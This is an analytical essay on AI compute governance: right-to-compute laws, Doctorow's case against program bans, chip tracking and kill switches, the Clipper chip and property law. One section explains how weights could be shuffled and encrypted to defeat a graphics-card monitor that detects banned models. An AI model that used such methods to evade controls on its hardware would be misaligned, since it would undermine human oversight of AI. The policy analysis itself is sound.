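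The act gives her no protection against the federal government. It applies to state and local bodies and disclaims any intention to pre-empt federal law, which a state cannot do because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Montana declared in 2009 that guns made and kept in the state were exempt from federal regulation, but a federal appeals court held in 2013 that the exemption was invalid. The Chip Security Act, the Sanders-Casar bill and any federal version of D would therefore apply in Montana as they would elsewhere.

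### The bills that followed

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of state legislators and businesses that drafts model bills, adopted its *Right to Compute Act* four months after Montana enacted its law. The bill copies Montana's test and its definition of a compelling interest but omits the duty to write a risk management policy. Other states have considered similar bills, with little success so far.

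New Hampshire considered two proposals. The first, a constitutional amendment providing that "the right of individuals to use computation resources shall not be infringed", was rejected by the House in a voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6*. The second, House Bill 1124, was similar to Montana's. It passed the House in March but went to interim study after a Senate vote in May, and Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) records that it did not become law.

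Ohio's bill has progressed further than South Carolina's. An Ohio House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had still not passed it in mid-August, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*. Unless both chambers pass the bill, it will expire with the two-year legislative term at the end of the year. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) went to a House committee in January and, according to LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657*, had not moved by June. Its session also ends in 2026.

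No comparable bill appears to have been introduced in Congress, though an online petition asks for a constitutional amendment. The closest federal proposal would limit state laws without giving computer owners any right of their own. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would block state rules on how developers build AI models. The block would last three years and could be renewed, but states could still regulate how people use AI. The draft would therefore help a developer facing conflicting state rules but not the bookkeeper, who is a user.

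### Individuals or data centres

Supporters present these laws as protection for ordinary people. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), by Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, calls the right a defence for individuals against government overreach and compares the computer to the abacus and the slide rule as an aid to thought. The State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* says the right protects owning and using hardware, software and algorithms for lawful purposes. The text of Montana's law supports this description, since anyone who owns a computer can invoke it and a city would have great difficulty stopping people from running AI models at home.

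Critics see the laws as limits on local government that suit large companies. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from the Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), a group that opposes state interference with local government, describes most right-to-compute bills as setting a very high legal standard for any local action that restricts AI. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes the laws' timing as convenient, since they appeared just as some of the largest companies were racing to build data centres.

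The supporters' own lobbying gives this objection some weight. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), testimony from a libertarian think tank, describes the right as one for "innovators". It asked Ohio legislators to narrow two of the bill's exceptions. One could have exposed AI companies to liability for content their users generate. The other, for public nuisances, might have let hostile localities extract money from data centres after they were built. Zolnikov told a reporter that he thought most states were going in the wrong direction because their AI rules "make it unfair to business".

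The texts are less one-sided than the lobbying. Montana lists data-centre nuisances as a compelling interest, so a town there can still act against noise or pollution if it chooses a narrow enough measure. A right is also still real if companies use it more often than individuals do. Newspapers and broadcasters have brought many of the cases that define free speech for everyone else. The better objection is that both texts bind cities and state agencies but leave the legislature free to restrict home computing. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* protects "any person's" use of a computer against cities and state agencies, but its definition of a state agency expressly leaves out the legislature. Montana's code files its act in a chapter on "state agency actions affecting private property".

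Legislators can write a right-to-compute law specifically for individuals, as Arizona did in April 2025. As MultiState describes it, the act stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. It is narrower than Montana's law and would not protect commercial data centres, but it also does not bind the state. The failed New Hampshire amendment also named individuals as the holders of the right, but as part of the state constitution it would have bound the legislature as well as the towns. The House committee that considered it voted 17–0 against, according to NH Cornerstone's *CACR6*.

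## Doctorow's argument that a ban on one program becomes control of the whole computer

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner against digital locks, raised an objection to limits on computing before the right-to-compute laws existed. A general-purpose computer can run any program. In a December talk in Berlin, *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), Doctorow argued that nobody can stop such a computer from running one particular program without taking control of the whole machine away from its owner. If he is right, a legislature that only wanted to keep one dangerous AI model off home computers would end up with something like control D, the monitor or kill switch in every graphics card.

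### From copy protection to computers in general

Doctorow began with digital rights management (DRM), the software that limits what buyers can do with films, music and books. A publisher that wanted to sell 24 hours' access to a film had to give the buyer the file, so it encrypted the file and supplied a program that unlocked it on the publisher's terms. But the buyer's computer then held the key, so the publisher had to stop her from finding the key, saving the unlocked film, and telling other people how she did it. After a 1996 treaty, countries made these acts illegal, but copying still became easier every year.

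He thinks legislators went wrong by relying on a rule of thumb that works well elsewhere. They can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Nobody asks them for a wheel that is useless to bank robbers, because no one knows how to make it. A computer seems to be like the car, a complicated product with removable features, but Doctorow says that for this purpose it is like the wheel. His argument has four premises:

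1. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one.
2. Whoever wants to enforce a ban on a program must therefore install software that watches what the owner runs, overrides her and resists removal.
3. Such software makes the computer less secure, because an attacker who takes it over gains the same powers.
4. Other industries and agencies fear other programs, and each will ask for the same control.

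He concludes that the bans will not stop determined people and will leave everyone else with computers that somebody else controls.

Doctorow expected some programs that "will even freak me out", and he could see why regulators might worry about home equipment for making organisms, but he objected to bans as the remedy. His argument is incomplete when the feared event is mass death, because even a ban that people sometimes evaded would be very valuable if it prevented half of such events.

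Doctorow does not share the fear behind AI controls. In April 2026, after a public discussion with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, he wrote in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, on his blog Pluralistic, "I don't think AI is intelligent". He compared Bengio's case to the old argument for believing in God because the possible loss is infinite, and complained that nobody could ever tell when that bet had failed. He fears powerful companies, and governments that can use them to switch off other countries' tractors and phones. He proposed that he and Bengio build open, auditable public software together now, and offered to help fight dangerous AI if it still loomed afterwards. The essay does not discuss limits on chips or licences for models, so applying his 2011 argument to them extends his view. Someone who fears AI much more than he does can still accept all four premises.

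### Blocking one model on a home computer

In autumn 2025 Doctorow restated his technical claim in Pluralistic's *The internet was made for privacy*, writing that there is no such thing as "Turing-complete minus one". A Turing-complete machine can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Henry Rice's 1953 proof partly supports him. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a particular way. A perfect filter is therefore impossible, but regulators may accept an imperfect one. Antivirus software catches many harmful programs, and most iPhone owners never break the lock that limits them to software Apple has approved.

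An AI model is hard to filter because it is mostly data, known as weights. The program that runs it can be very short. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one for Meta's Llama 2 models in about 700 lines of code, and it mostly multiplies and adds. Banning that program would be hopeless, since any competent programmer could write another. To block the model, officials would instead have to recognise the weights or the calculation.

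The easiest way to recognise a file is by its fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents. But changing one of the 30 billion weights in the bookkeeper's model would change the fingerprint without noticeably affecting the answers. A looser comparison could catch near-copies, and the owner could then rearrange the file. In a simple layer of a neural network, one table of weights, W₁, turns the input x into a list of intermediate values. A fixed function f adjusts each value separately, and a second table, W₂, combines the results:

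y = W₂ f(W₁x)

Let P be an operation that shuffles the intermediate values, and Pᵀ the one that puts them back in order. Since f treats each value separately, it makes no difference whether the shuffle comes before or after it:

W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

The shuffled file holds its numbers in a different order but gives exactly the same answers. An inspector could undo a simple shuffle by sorting the rows, but the owner could then encrypt the file and decrypt each part only as the program needs it.

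A monitor inside the graphics card would have access to the decrypted numbers, but it would have to read them from the card's memory to identify which model a user was running. Large multiplications alone are weak evidence that someone is running a model, because games and photo editors use them too.

In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia sold consumer graphics cards that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. Within weeks, the company mistakenly released software that removed the limit on one model, and by the middle of 2022 mining programs had restored full speed. Nvidia had an easier job than a regulator would, because Ethereum mining used one public algorithm that miners could not change.

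A stricter card could run only approved models. That would be harder to get around, but anyone who built or fine-tuned their own model would need permission to use it. Doctorow's technical premise therefore holds in a modified form: a blocker either misses versions of the banned model or blocks much else.

### Software that resists removal

Whether a ban on a program leads to watching the computer's owner depends on how the government plans to enforce it. Many countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse images, and police find offenders through website operators, tip-offs and payment records, then seize computers with a warrant. They miss many offenders, but they do not need software on everybody's machine. Doctorow's argument holds when a government wants to prevent every forbidden act instead of punishing some of them afterwards. People who fear a catastrophe usually want prevention,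 so the argument applies more to their proposals than to ordinary criminal law.

Wi-Fi routers show how a narrow technical rule can lead to control of a whole device. In the 2011 talk, Doctorow worried about radios whose behaviour depends on software. Three years later the Federal Communications Commission, the US radio regulator, required makers of some routers to prevent software changes that would push the radio outside its permitted settings. One manufacturer, TP-Link, responded by stopping owners from replacing the software at all, which the commission had not asked for but Doctorow had predicted. In a 2016 settlement with the commission over a separate breach, TP-Link agreed to work on letting owners install other software again.

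Doctorow's evidence on security includes 6 million Sony music CDs that secretly installed a rootkit, a program that conceals itself from the computer's owner, to block copying. Other people's malware soon used the rootkit to hide. Doctorow (2012), in *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, adds a Greek case, in which unknown people switched on a dormant wiretapping facility in a phone network and listened to senior figures. Both cases show that outsiders can exploit controls built into a system. Critics made the same point about the Clipper chip, a 1990s American design for government access to encrypted calls, and Nvidia makes it about kill switches.

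Doctorow objects to security chips only when someone other than the computer's owner controls them. Many computers contain a trusted platform module, a small chip that can check whether somebody has altered the software. In what he calls "certainty" mode, the owner chooses whose software to trust and can use the chip to see what is running. In "lockdown" mode, someone else chooses, and the owner cannot override the choice. Even for lockdown, his claim that DRM "makes overall security weaker" is too sweeping, because a phone that runs only approved programs also blocks a lot of malware, which helps owners who could not spot it themselves. The danger is greatest when one hidden switch controls millions of machines, as it would under D.

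### Gun parts and children's ages

Doctorow predicted in 2011 that other groups would follow the entertainment industry, citing 3D printers and files for converting rifles to automatic fire. In 2026 New York and then California passed laws requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* reports that Colorado and Washington are considering similar measures.

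Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September. In *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026), the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said a printed gun has no serial number or "paper trail" and that the law stops such weapons "at the source". The law would require a printer to hold each job until an algorithm has checked that the file will not produce a firearm or a part that turns one into a machine gun.

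A printer is poorly suited to making that check. *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains that a printer follows a list of movements with no information about the overall object. The algorithm would have to work out the shape and decide whether it was a gun part. TechRadar notes that a user could evade it by changing the dimensions or splitting the design into pieces, while it might flag harmless tubes and brackets. Colour photocopiers have refused banknotes for years because central banks print a pattern on the notes for machines to detect, but designers of illegal guns will not add such a pattern. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert who sympathises with the aim, called New York's proposal "the same problem as DRM".

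California's early drafts closely matched Doctorow's prediction. Techdirt's *California’s 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* (2026) described a version from April that would have forbidden owners to disable the blocking software. The final law is much more cautious. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), nothing happens until ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard and the state's Department of Justice finds that it shows the technology is feasible. The department then has up to 24 months to write the requirements, and the restriction on sales begins a year later. If the department approved a standard in July 2027 and used all its time, the restriction would start in about July 2030. If no standard appears by July 2029, the department can stop looking. TechRadar adds that the law does not affect existing printers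 or prohibit people from owning or using a printer without the blocker.

The second California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, concerns computers directly. From 1 January 2027, it requires companies that control operating systems to ask for the user's age or birth date at account setup. The operating system must then tell app stores and developers whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 or over. Mynavi News' *カリフォルニア州、LinuxをOSの「年齢確認義務」から除外へ* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Devices already in use have until 1 July 2027.

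The act as passed in 2025 alarmed developers of open-source operating systems such as Linux, which anyone may copy and alter. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, pointed out that it made no exception for them. In *Another volley in the war on general purpose computing*, LWN reader Karellen (2026) saw the act as an attempt to require a machine that runs only good programs. The act bans no program and lets people type in any age they like, so that description is wrong. But the developers did have a problem. A volunteer can add the age question to a Linux system, but anyone who receives a copy can remove it and pass the system on. To enforce the duty, California would have had to forbid people to modify their own software.

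California's amending law, Assembly Bill 1856, exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* records votes of 40–0 in the Senate and 69–0 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. Legislators also dropped a proposal to extend the law to web browsers, which EFF had criticised in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026).

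The exemption may not protect Linux users from every effect. System76, which sells Linux computers, warned in a statement quoted on Hacker News that apps receiving no age signal would assume the user was a young child, leaving Linux users with a "nerfed internet". Another of the September laws, described in Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, gave the signal a second use before the first had begun. It requires platforms to use the same age checks before showing addictive features such as endless feeds.

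Doctorow was right that people with other fears would ask for controls on general-purpose machines, and the age signal shows how quickly such a control can be put to new uses. There is less evidence that they will get what he feared. In this case, after engineers and campaigners objected, legislators dropped the parts that would have required locking the owner out. Fifteen years after his talk, the bookkeeper can still run any program she likes on an ordinary desktop computer.

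### Owners and users

In his 2012 talk, Doctorow complicates the slogan "you bought it, you own it". Many people use computers owned by others, such as an employer or a school, and if ownership determines who controls the machine, the employer may spy on everything they do. He imagines a child whose religious parents pay for her hearing implant and ask for software that stops her from hearing blasphemy. He thinks users need their own rights, grounded in human rights, but admits he does not know how to reconcile them with owners' rights.

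The distinction between owners and users matters for AI because many people who need powerful chips rent them. The bookkeeper owns the card on her desk, but if she rented an H100 to fine-tune her model, she would only be a user. An objection based purely on property would then protect the cloud company, which might want to monitor her for its own reasons. Montana's act partly avoids this problem because it protects people who "make use of" computers as well as those who own them, but only against the government.

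### Large clusters and falling thresholds

Supporters of compute governance can accept Doctorow's argument about home computers and reply that they do not propose to regulate them. A government can inspect large clusters, check who buys data-centre chips, or stop a developer from publishing a model without installing anything on a private desktop. Doctorow came close to allowing this in 2012. He disliked regulators controlling the software in aircraft and nuclear plants, but thought it might not "leak out" into daily life, because those industries are already subject to surprise inspections and special reporting rules. A data centre with thousands of H100s has more in common with such industrial sites than with a desktop computer.

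Critics answer that the line between the two will move as developers learn to train models with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. Suppose that rate continues, and that an international authority adopts the MIRI treaty's limits of 16 H100-equivalents and 10^24 FLOP. Four years would bring six halvings, which is a 64-fold reduction:

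10^24 FLOP ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s that would have needed four to seven years for the original run could do the equivalent one in 23 to 38 days. To keep that capability as far out of reach as before, the authority would have to cut the limit on holdings by the same factor:

16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 H100-equivalents.

A single RTX 5090 home card counts as about 0.4. The authority would be regulating people who play games.

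The estimate is uncertain because Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. At 14 months, the limit would fall only to about 1.5 H100-equivalents, or nearly four home cards. Progress may also slow, but the downward trend is hard to dispute.

Whether officials would keep lowering a computing threshold depends on why they set it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, and presidents repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary machines caught up. In 1999 Apple advertised that its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough for the government to classify as a weapon. Export controls aim to preserve a lead over other countries, so officials can raise the limit as everyone's computers improve. A rule to prevent a catastrophe targets a fixed capability, such as help with making a virus, which does not become safer when more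 people can afford it. As computers improved, officials would have to lower the limit, find another defence or accept the risk. Lowering the limit would be unpopular with voters who own graphics cards, so the critics have identified a source of pressure but have not shown that legislators would give in to it.

### Which of the test controls it reaches

Doctorow's argument largely does not apply to Control A, location checks on exported data-centre chips, because the control bans no program, does not cover home machines, and lets an exporter comply through an audit. The security objection has some force if the check relies on built-in software that the chip's owner cannot inspect.

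Whether Doctorow's argument applies to Control B, the register and monitoring of larger holdings, depends on the monitoring method. Visits by inspectors resemble the supervision of power plants, which Doctorow thought might stay contained. A reporting device that the owner cannot remove would be the watching software he describes, installed in the machines of small companies, universities and a few individuals. B is also the control most easily extended to smaller holdings, because a later official can lower its threshold.

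Control C requires a licence to share dangerous weights and a licence to hold them. The sharing licence applies mainly to developers and hosts and requires nothing on the bookkeeper's computer. The holding licence applies to her too, but police could enforce it by investigating suspects, as they do for other possession offences. To prevent anyone from running an unlicensed copy, the government would need software or hardware that checks what every computer is running, which is control D.

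Doctorow's argument applies in full to D. D would put a monitoring mechanism in every card, whether or not its owner had done anything wrong, and whoever took over that mechanism could spy on or disable millions of computers. Once the mechanism existed, an agency that feared a different program would only have to ask for it to be added to the list.

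## Ownership of hardware and remote kill switches

Control D would let someone the bookkeeper has never met turn off the graphics card on her desk. People call this power a "kill switch", but they also use the term for several weaker powers, some of which would never stop a chip from working. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said officials were discussing changes to chips that would make them easier to track (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia published a criticism of kill switches around the same time. A good argument against kill switches may not work against location tracking, because a chip that reports its location keeps running.

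### Four powers over a chip after its sale

These powers usually depend on cryptographic keys. A key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign a message so that the recipient can check where it came from.

| Power | Who holds the key | What the owner loses | If the machine stays offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the chip | The chip signs its replies; whoever runs the checking server gets the result | Secrecy about where the hardware is | The check fails, but the chip works |
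| Limiting its performance | The maker, which sets the limit at the factory or in signed software updates | Speed, perhaps only for certain work | The limit stays as it was |
| Refusing to renew a permission | The body that signs each renewal | All use, once the last permission expires | The chip stops |
| Shutting it off on command | Whoever can sign the command | All use, at once | The chip keeps working |

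Owners can track the location of their own chips. Reuters reported that Alphabet tracks its AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, shows customers who enrol where their chips are. The news site Parameter quotes Nvidia's description of the tool as "read-only telemetry", meaning it sends out measurements and cannot disable a chip. If a government demands the location data, the owner is worse off, but she can still use all her chips.

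In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Such a limit is more worrying if the maker can tighten it after the sale. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that left such throttling to a later study and prohibited features that disable a chip without due process.

A lapsed permission and a shutdown command both disable the owner's chip, but a command has to reach the chip, so a smuggler can escape it by unplugging the network cable. A permission, like the expiring certificate that Sastry and colleagues sketched, runs out by itself. That helps a regulator stop smugglers, but it also disables the chip of a bookkeeper who works offline. If the office that signs the renewals breaks down, every chip that needs them stops. A thief who steals the key for shutdown commands can turn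 off other people's machines, while one who steals the key for renewals can only keep machines running that the regulator wanted to stop.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips when he worked as a physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned one set of rules to track exported chips and another to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Tom's Hardware judged the start-up rule significantly harder to engineer. In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a bill the following year requiring a licence to operate an advanced processor, which would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bookkeeper's card would probably not count as advanced, but the plan would still extend American law from tracking where chips are to controlling whether they may run.

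### Nvidia's objections

David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues that good security has several layers, so that no single failure brings down a system, and that a built-in switch is a single point of failure because an attacker who gains control of it can use it wherever it exists. Nvidia's chips run MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic lights as well as AI models. Reber also calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw, and hardware is harder to fix than software.

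The objection is strongest against a shutdown command that works on every chip. Designers could give each chip its own key, but someone would have to store all the keys, and attackers would target that store. The objection is much weaker against read-only tracking, because a thief who broke into a tracking server would learn where the devices were but could not turn them off.

Reber rejects the comparison between kill switches in chips and phones that people can find or wipe remotely. He says the phone features are optional software that the user controls, whereas a kill switch in a chip is like a dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it sold.

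California's phone-theft law of 2014 shows that a state can require a kill switch in a consumer product without giving officials control of it, although supporters of kill switches can also cite the law. It required smartphones made from July 2015 for sale in the state to include a feature that could make them unusable to a thief. The phone had to offer the feature during setup, but the owner could decline it. An owner who recovered the phone had to be able to restore it. Government agencies normally needed a court order to use the feature to interrupt someone's service.

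The phone owner still lacks complete control, because her command usually travels through Apple's or Google's servers, and she relies on the company to follow her commands and no one else's. The law lets her decide whether to disable the phone and lets her restore it afterward, but control D would not let her do either.

In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and some of it ended up more than 1,000 kilometres away in Chechnya, CNN reported. The machines had been locked remotely, so the thieves could not use them, though they could still sell them for parts. Few people would object to this use of a remote lock, since it served the rightful owner. But a farmer who buys such a tractor gets the same lock, and must trust the company, and any government that can put pressure on it, not to use it against him.

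### Nvidia's interests and the report of November 2026

Nvidia had commercial reasons to object. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before the post over possible tracking in the H20, a chip that Washington had recently approved for export to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that Nvidia published the post in both English and Chinese. Nvidia had said that the halt in H20 sales lowered its revenue forecast by about $8 billion, and it expected sales to resume soon. It needed to convince Chinese buyers that its chips contained no tracker and to dissuade American legislators from requiring one.

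None of this makes the security argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the industry's other claims more closely. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

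Foster's account is second-hand and comes from an advocate, but it is plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, points out that Nvidia had already called software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Infeasibility is therefore a poor objection to control A, the location checks on exported data-centre chips. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports the trade groups' other objection, that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and give Chinese competitors more of the market. That could be true however well the tracking worked. Foster's account does not support the case for a kill switch, because a company may be able to locate a chip without being able to build a switch that attackers cannot steal.

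### The Clipper chip

Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Officials wanted Americans to have strong encryption but feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so they proposed key escrow, in which the government keeps a copy of the key to each device. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) is a first-hand account of what went wrong by Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at the telephone company AT&T at the time of the Clipper proposal.

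In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with an ordinary cipher. The government persuaded the company to use the Clipper chip instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model. No other company ever made a full product with the chip.

Two Clipper phones agreed on a fresh key for each call. Before they could talk, each chip also sent a 128-bit block of data for the police, with three parts:

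32 bits (chip's serial number) + 80 bits (the call's key, in encrypted form) + 16 bits (a checksum) = 128 bits.

Police who had recorded a call could decrypt the block with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number. They then asked two agencies for their halves of that chip's own key, and needed both halves to unlock the key to the call. Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the police needed a court order to get the halves, so the system had more safeguards than most proposals for switches in chips.

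The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid block, but Blaze found a way around this. The chip did not have the other chip's secret, so it could not check whether the block contained the right call key. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Anyone could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about that many attempts. The call would then go ahead with strong encryption, and the police would find only nonsense in the block. Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, and the New York Times reported it. By 1996 the chip had been abandoned.

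Reber says the flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, which loosely describes a flaw that let users escape the government's access. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, who pointed out that Blaze's paper did not question the security Clipper offered its users. Nobody is known to have stolen the escrowed keys, though with so few phones in use there was little reason to try. In 1997 Blaze and other leading cryptographers warned that any such store of keys would create new weaknesses. The Greek wiretapping case that Doctorow cites is better evidence that outsiders can turn a built-in control against the people it was supposed to protect.

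Clipper is a stronger precedent for Nvidia's fear of losing customers. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the policy, and argue that key escrow finally failed because the industry warned it would restrict American companies' growth abroad. They acknowledge that former officials and activists may have shaped their recollections to defend what they did. Still, a foreign company had an obvious reason to avoid a phone that Washington could unlock. Buyers in the 1990s could turn to free encryption software. Someone who needs the fastest AI chips has fewer alternatives, so a compulsory switch might survive the market pressure that defeated Clipper.

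### Property, compensation and a hearing

Owning something normally includes the right to use it and to keep other people from interfering with it. A remote kill switch weakens both rights even if nobody ever uses it, because the owner can use her hardware only as long as someone else allows it. It is less clear whether the law compensates her for that.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Three Supreme Court cases give owners their best arguments:

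- *Loretto v Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings. The cable on Jean Loretto's roof was less than half an inch thick, but the court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however small.
- *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015) extended this protection to movable goods. Officials had demanded 47 per cent of raisin growers' crop in one season to keep prices up, and the court held that the government must pay for raisins just as it must for land.
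- *Cedar Point Nursery v Hassid* (2021) struck at a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The court held that a right of access can be a taking even when it is temporary.

An owner could argue that a standing power to disable her computer remotely is a physical taking, like the cable on the landlord's roof in *Loretto* or the union organisers' right to enter a farm in *Cedar Point*. The comparison is imperfect. *Loretto* suggested that the answer might differ if the law required landlords to install the equipment and they owned it, and the computer's owner would own the switch too. *Cedar Point* concerned people entering land, and the court said that reasonable health and safety inspections required for a licence are generally not takings. *Horne* distinguished seizing raisins from limiting their sale, though both can cost a grower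 the same amount. An owner keeps possession of a computer that an official turns off, so a court might well treat the switch as a limit on use rather than a physical taking.

Limits on how owners use their property rarely lead to compensation. American courts usually weigh the owner's financial loss, what she could reasonably expect when she invested, and the character of the government's action. Supporters of a switch therefore have a good reply for future hardware, because buyers who are warned about the switch cannot expect a card without one. A warning would not help with cards that people already own, and buying a card is weak evidence of consent if every new card has a switch. In *Horne*, the government similarly argued that growers who disliked the rule could plant something else or sell their grapes for wine, and the court rejected the argument.

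The government can also restrict dangerous property without paying. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Kansas brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. In 2018 federal officials ordered owners of bump stocks, which make a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, to destroy them or hand them in. An appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, although the Supreme Court later struck down the order on other grounds. These cases help a government only if it can show that the property is dangerous. In *Horne*, the Court distinguished hazardous pesticides from raisins, which it called a "healthy snack", and a card used for games and tax records seems more like raisins than pesticides.

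Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights leads to a similar dispute. It protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, and the European Court of Human Rights treats depriving someone of property differently from controlling its use. A government must normally pay compensation related to the property's value when it deprives someone of it, but often need not when it controls its use. In 1986 the court ruled against a German company whose gold coins British customs had kept after smugglers brought them in. It treated the loss as part of a control on use, but also asked whether the company had had a reasonable opportunity to put its case to the authorities.

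The best legal objection to an automatic kill switch may be that the owner gets no hearing. In *Fuentes v Shevin* (1972), a sheriff seized Margarita Fuentes's stove and stereo because a shop claimed that she had missed payments. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a chance to object first. The court allows exceptions in emergencies, and in 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once, since the mine owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A lawful switch could follow that model, with named officials, written reasons and a judge who could quickly order the chip back on. A switch that works by letting a permission expire has none of these safeguards unless the legislature adds them, and the owner may not know whether an official cut her off or a server failed.

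### Weekly permission for everyone or no one

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a switch that could not target individuals. In his January essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) prefers to make people liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a delay that long could be decisive if near-superintelligent AI began to act dangerously.

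Under Vitalik Buterin's scheme, industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would not need the signatures. The signed message would not name a particular machine, so the same signatures would work on every chip. If the three bodies let a hospital or an army keep running its AI hardware during a pause, anyone with a copy of the signatures could do the same. To stop the bodies from secretly passing signatures to a favoured government, Buterin suggests that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers share.

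This answers the fear that an official will switch off a critic or a rival company. It also makes forgery difficult. If an attacker had a 1 in 100 chance of stealing each body's key, and the three thefts were independent, the chance of getting all three would be

(1/100)³ = 1 in 1,000,000.

The same rule makes an accidental shutdown more likely, because all three signatures must arrive every week. Suppose each body has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given week. Three bodies must supply 156 signatures a year, and the chance that at least one fails to arrive is

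1 − 0.999^156 ≈ 14 per cent.

With a single signer it would be about 5 per cent. The real figures could be far better or worse, but requiring three signatures gives each body a veto over most of the world's AI computing, which it could threaten to use. The bodies could sign several weeks in advance to allow for mistakes, but a pause would then take that long to start. Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure therefore remains, at least for accidents and blackmail.

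The all-or-nothing rule also weakens owners' legal position, because American courts don't normally require individual hearings for a measure that applies to everyone. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver had no right to a hearing when the state raised the taxable value of all their property by 40 per cent. A pause might not require compensation either, because in 2002 the court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. So an owner who had done nothing wrong could lose the use of her chips for two years with no hearing and no payment. Buterin accepts this in return for treating everyone equally, and people who care more about fair treatment than about an absolute right to use their property may agree.

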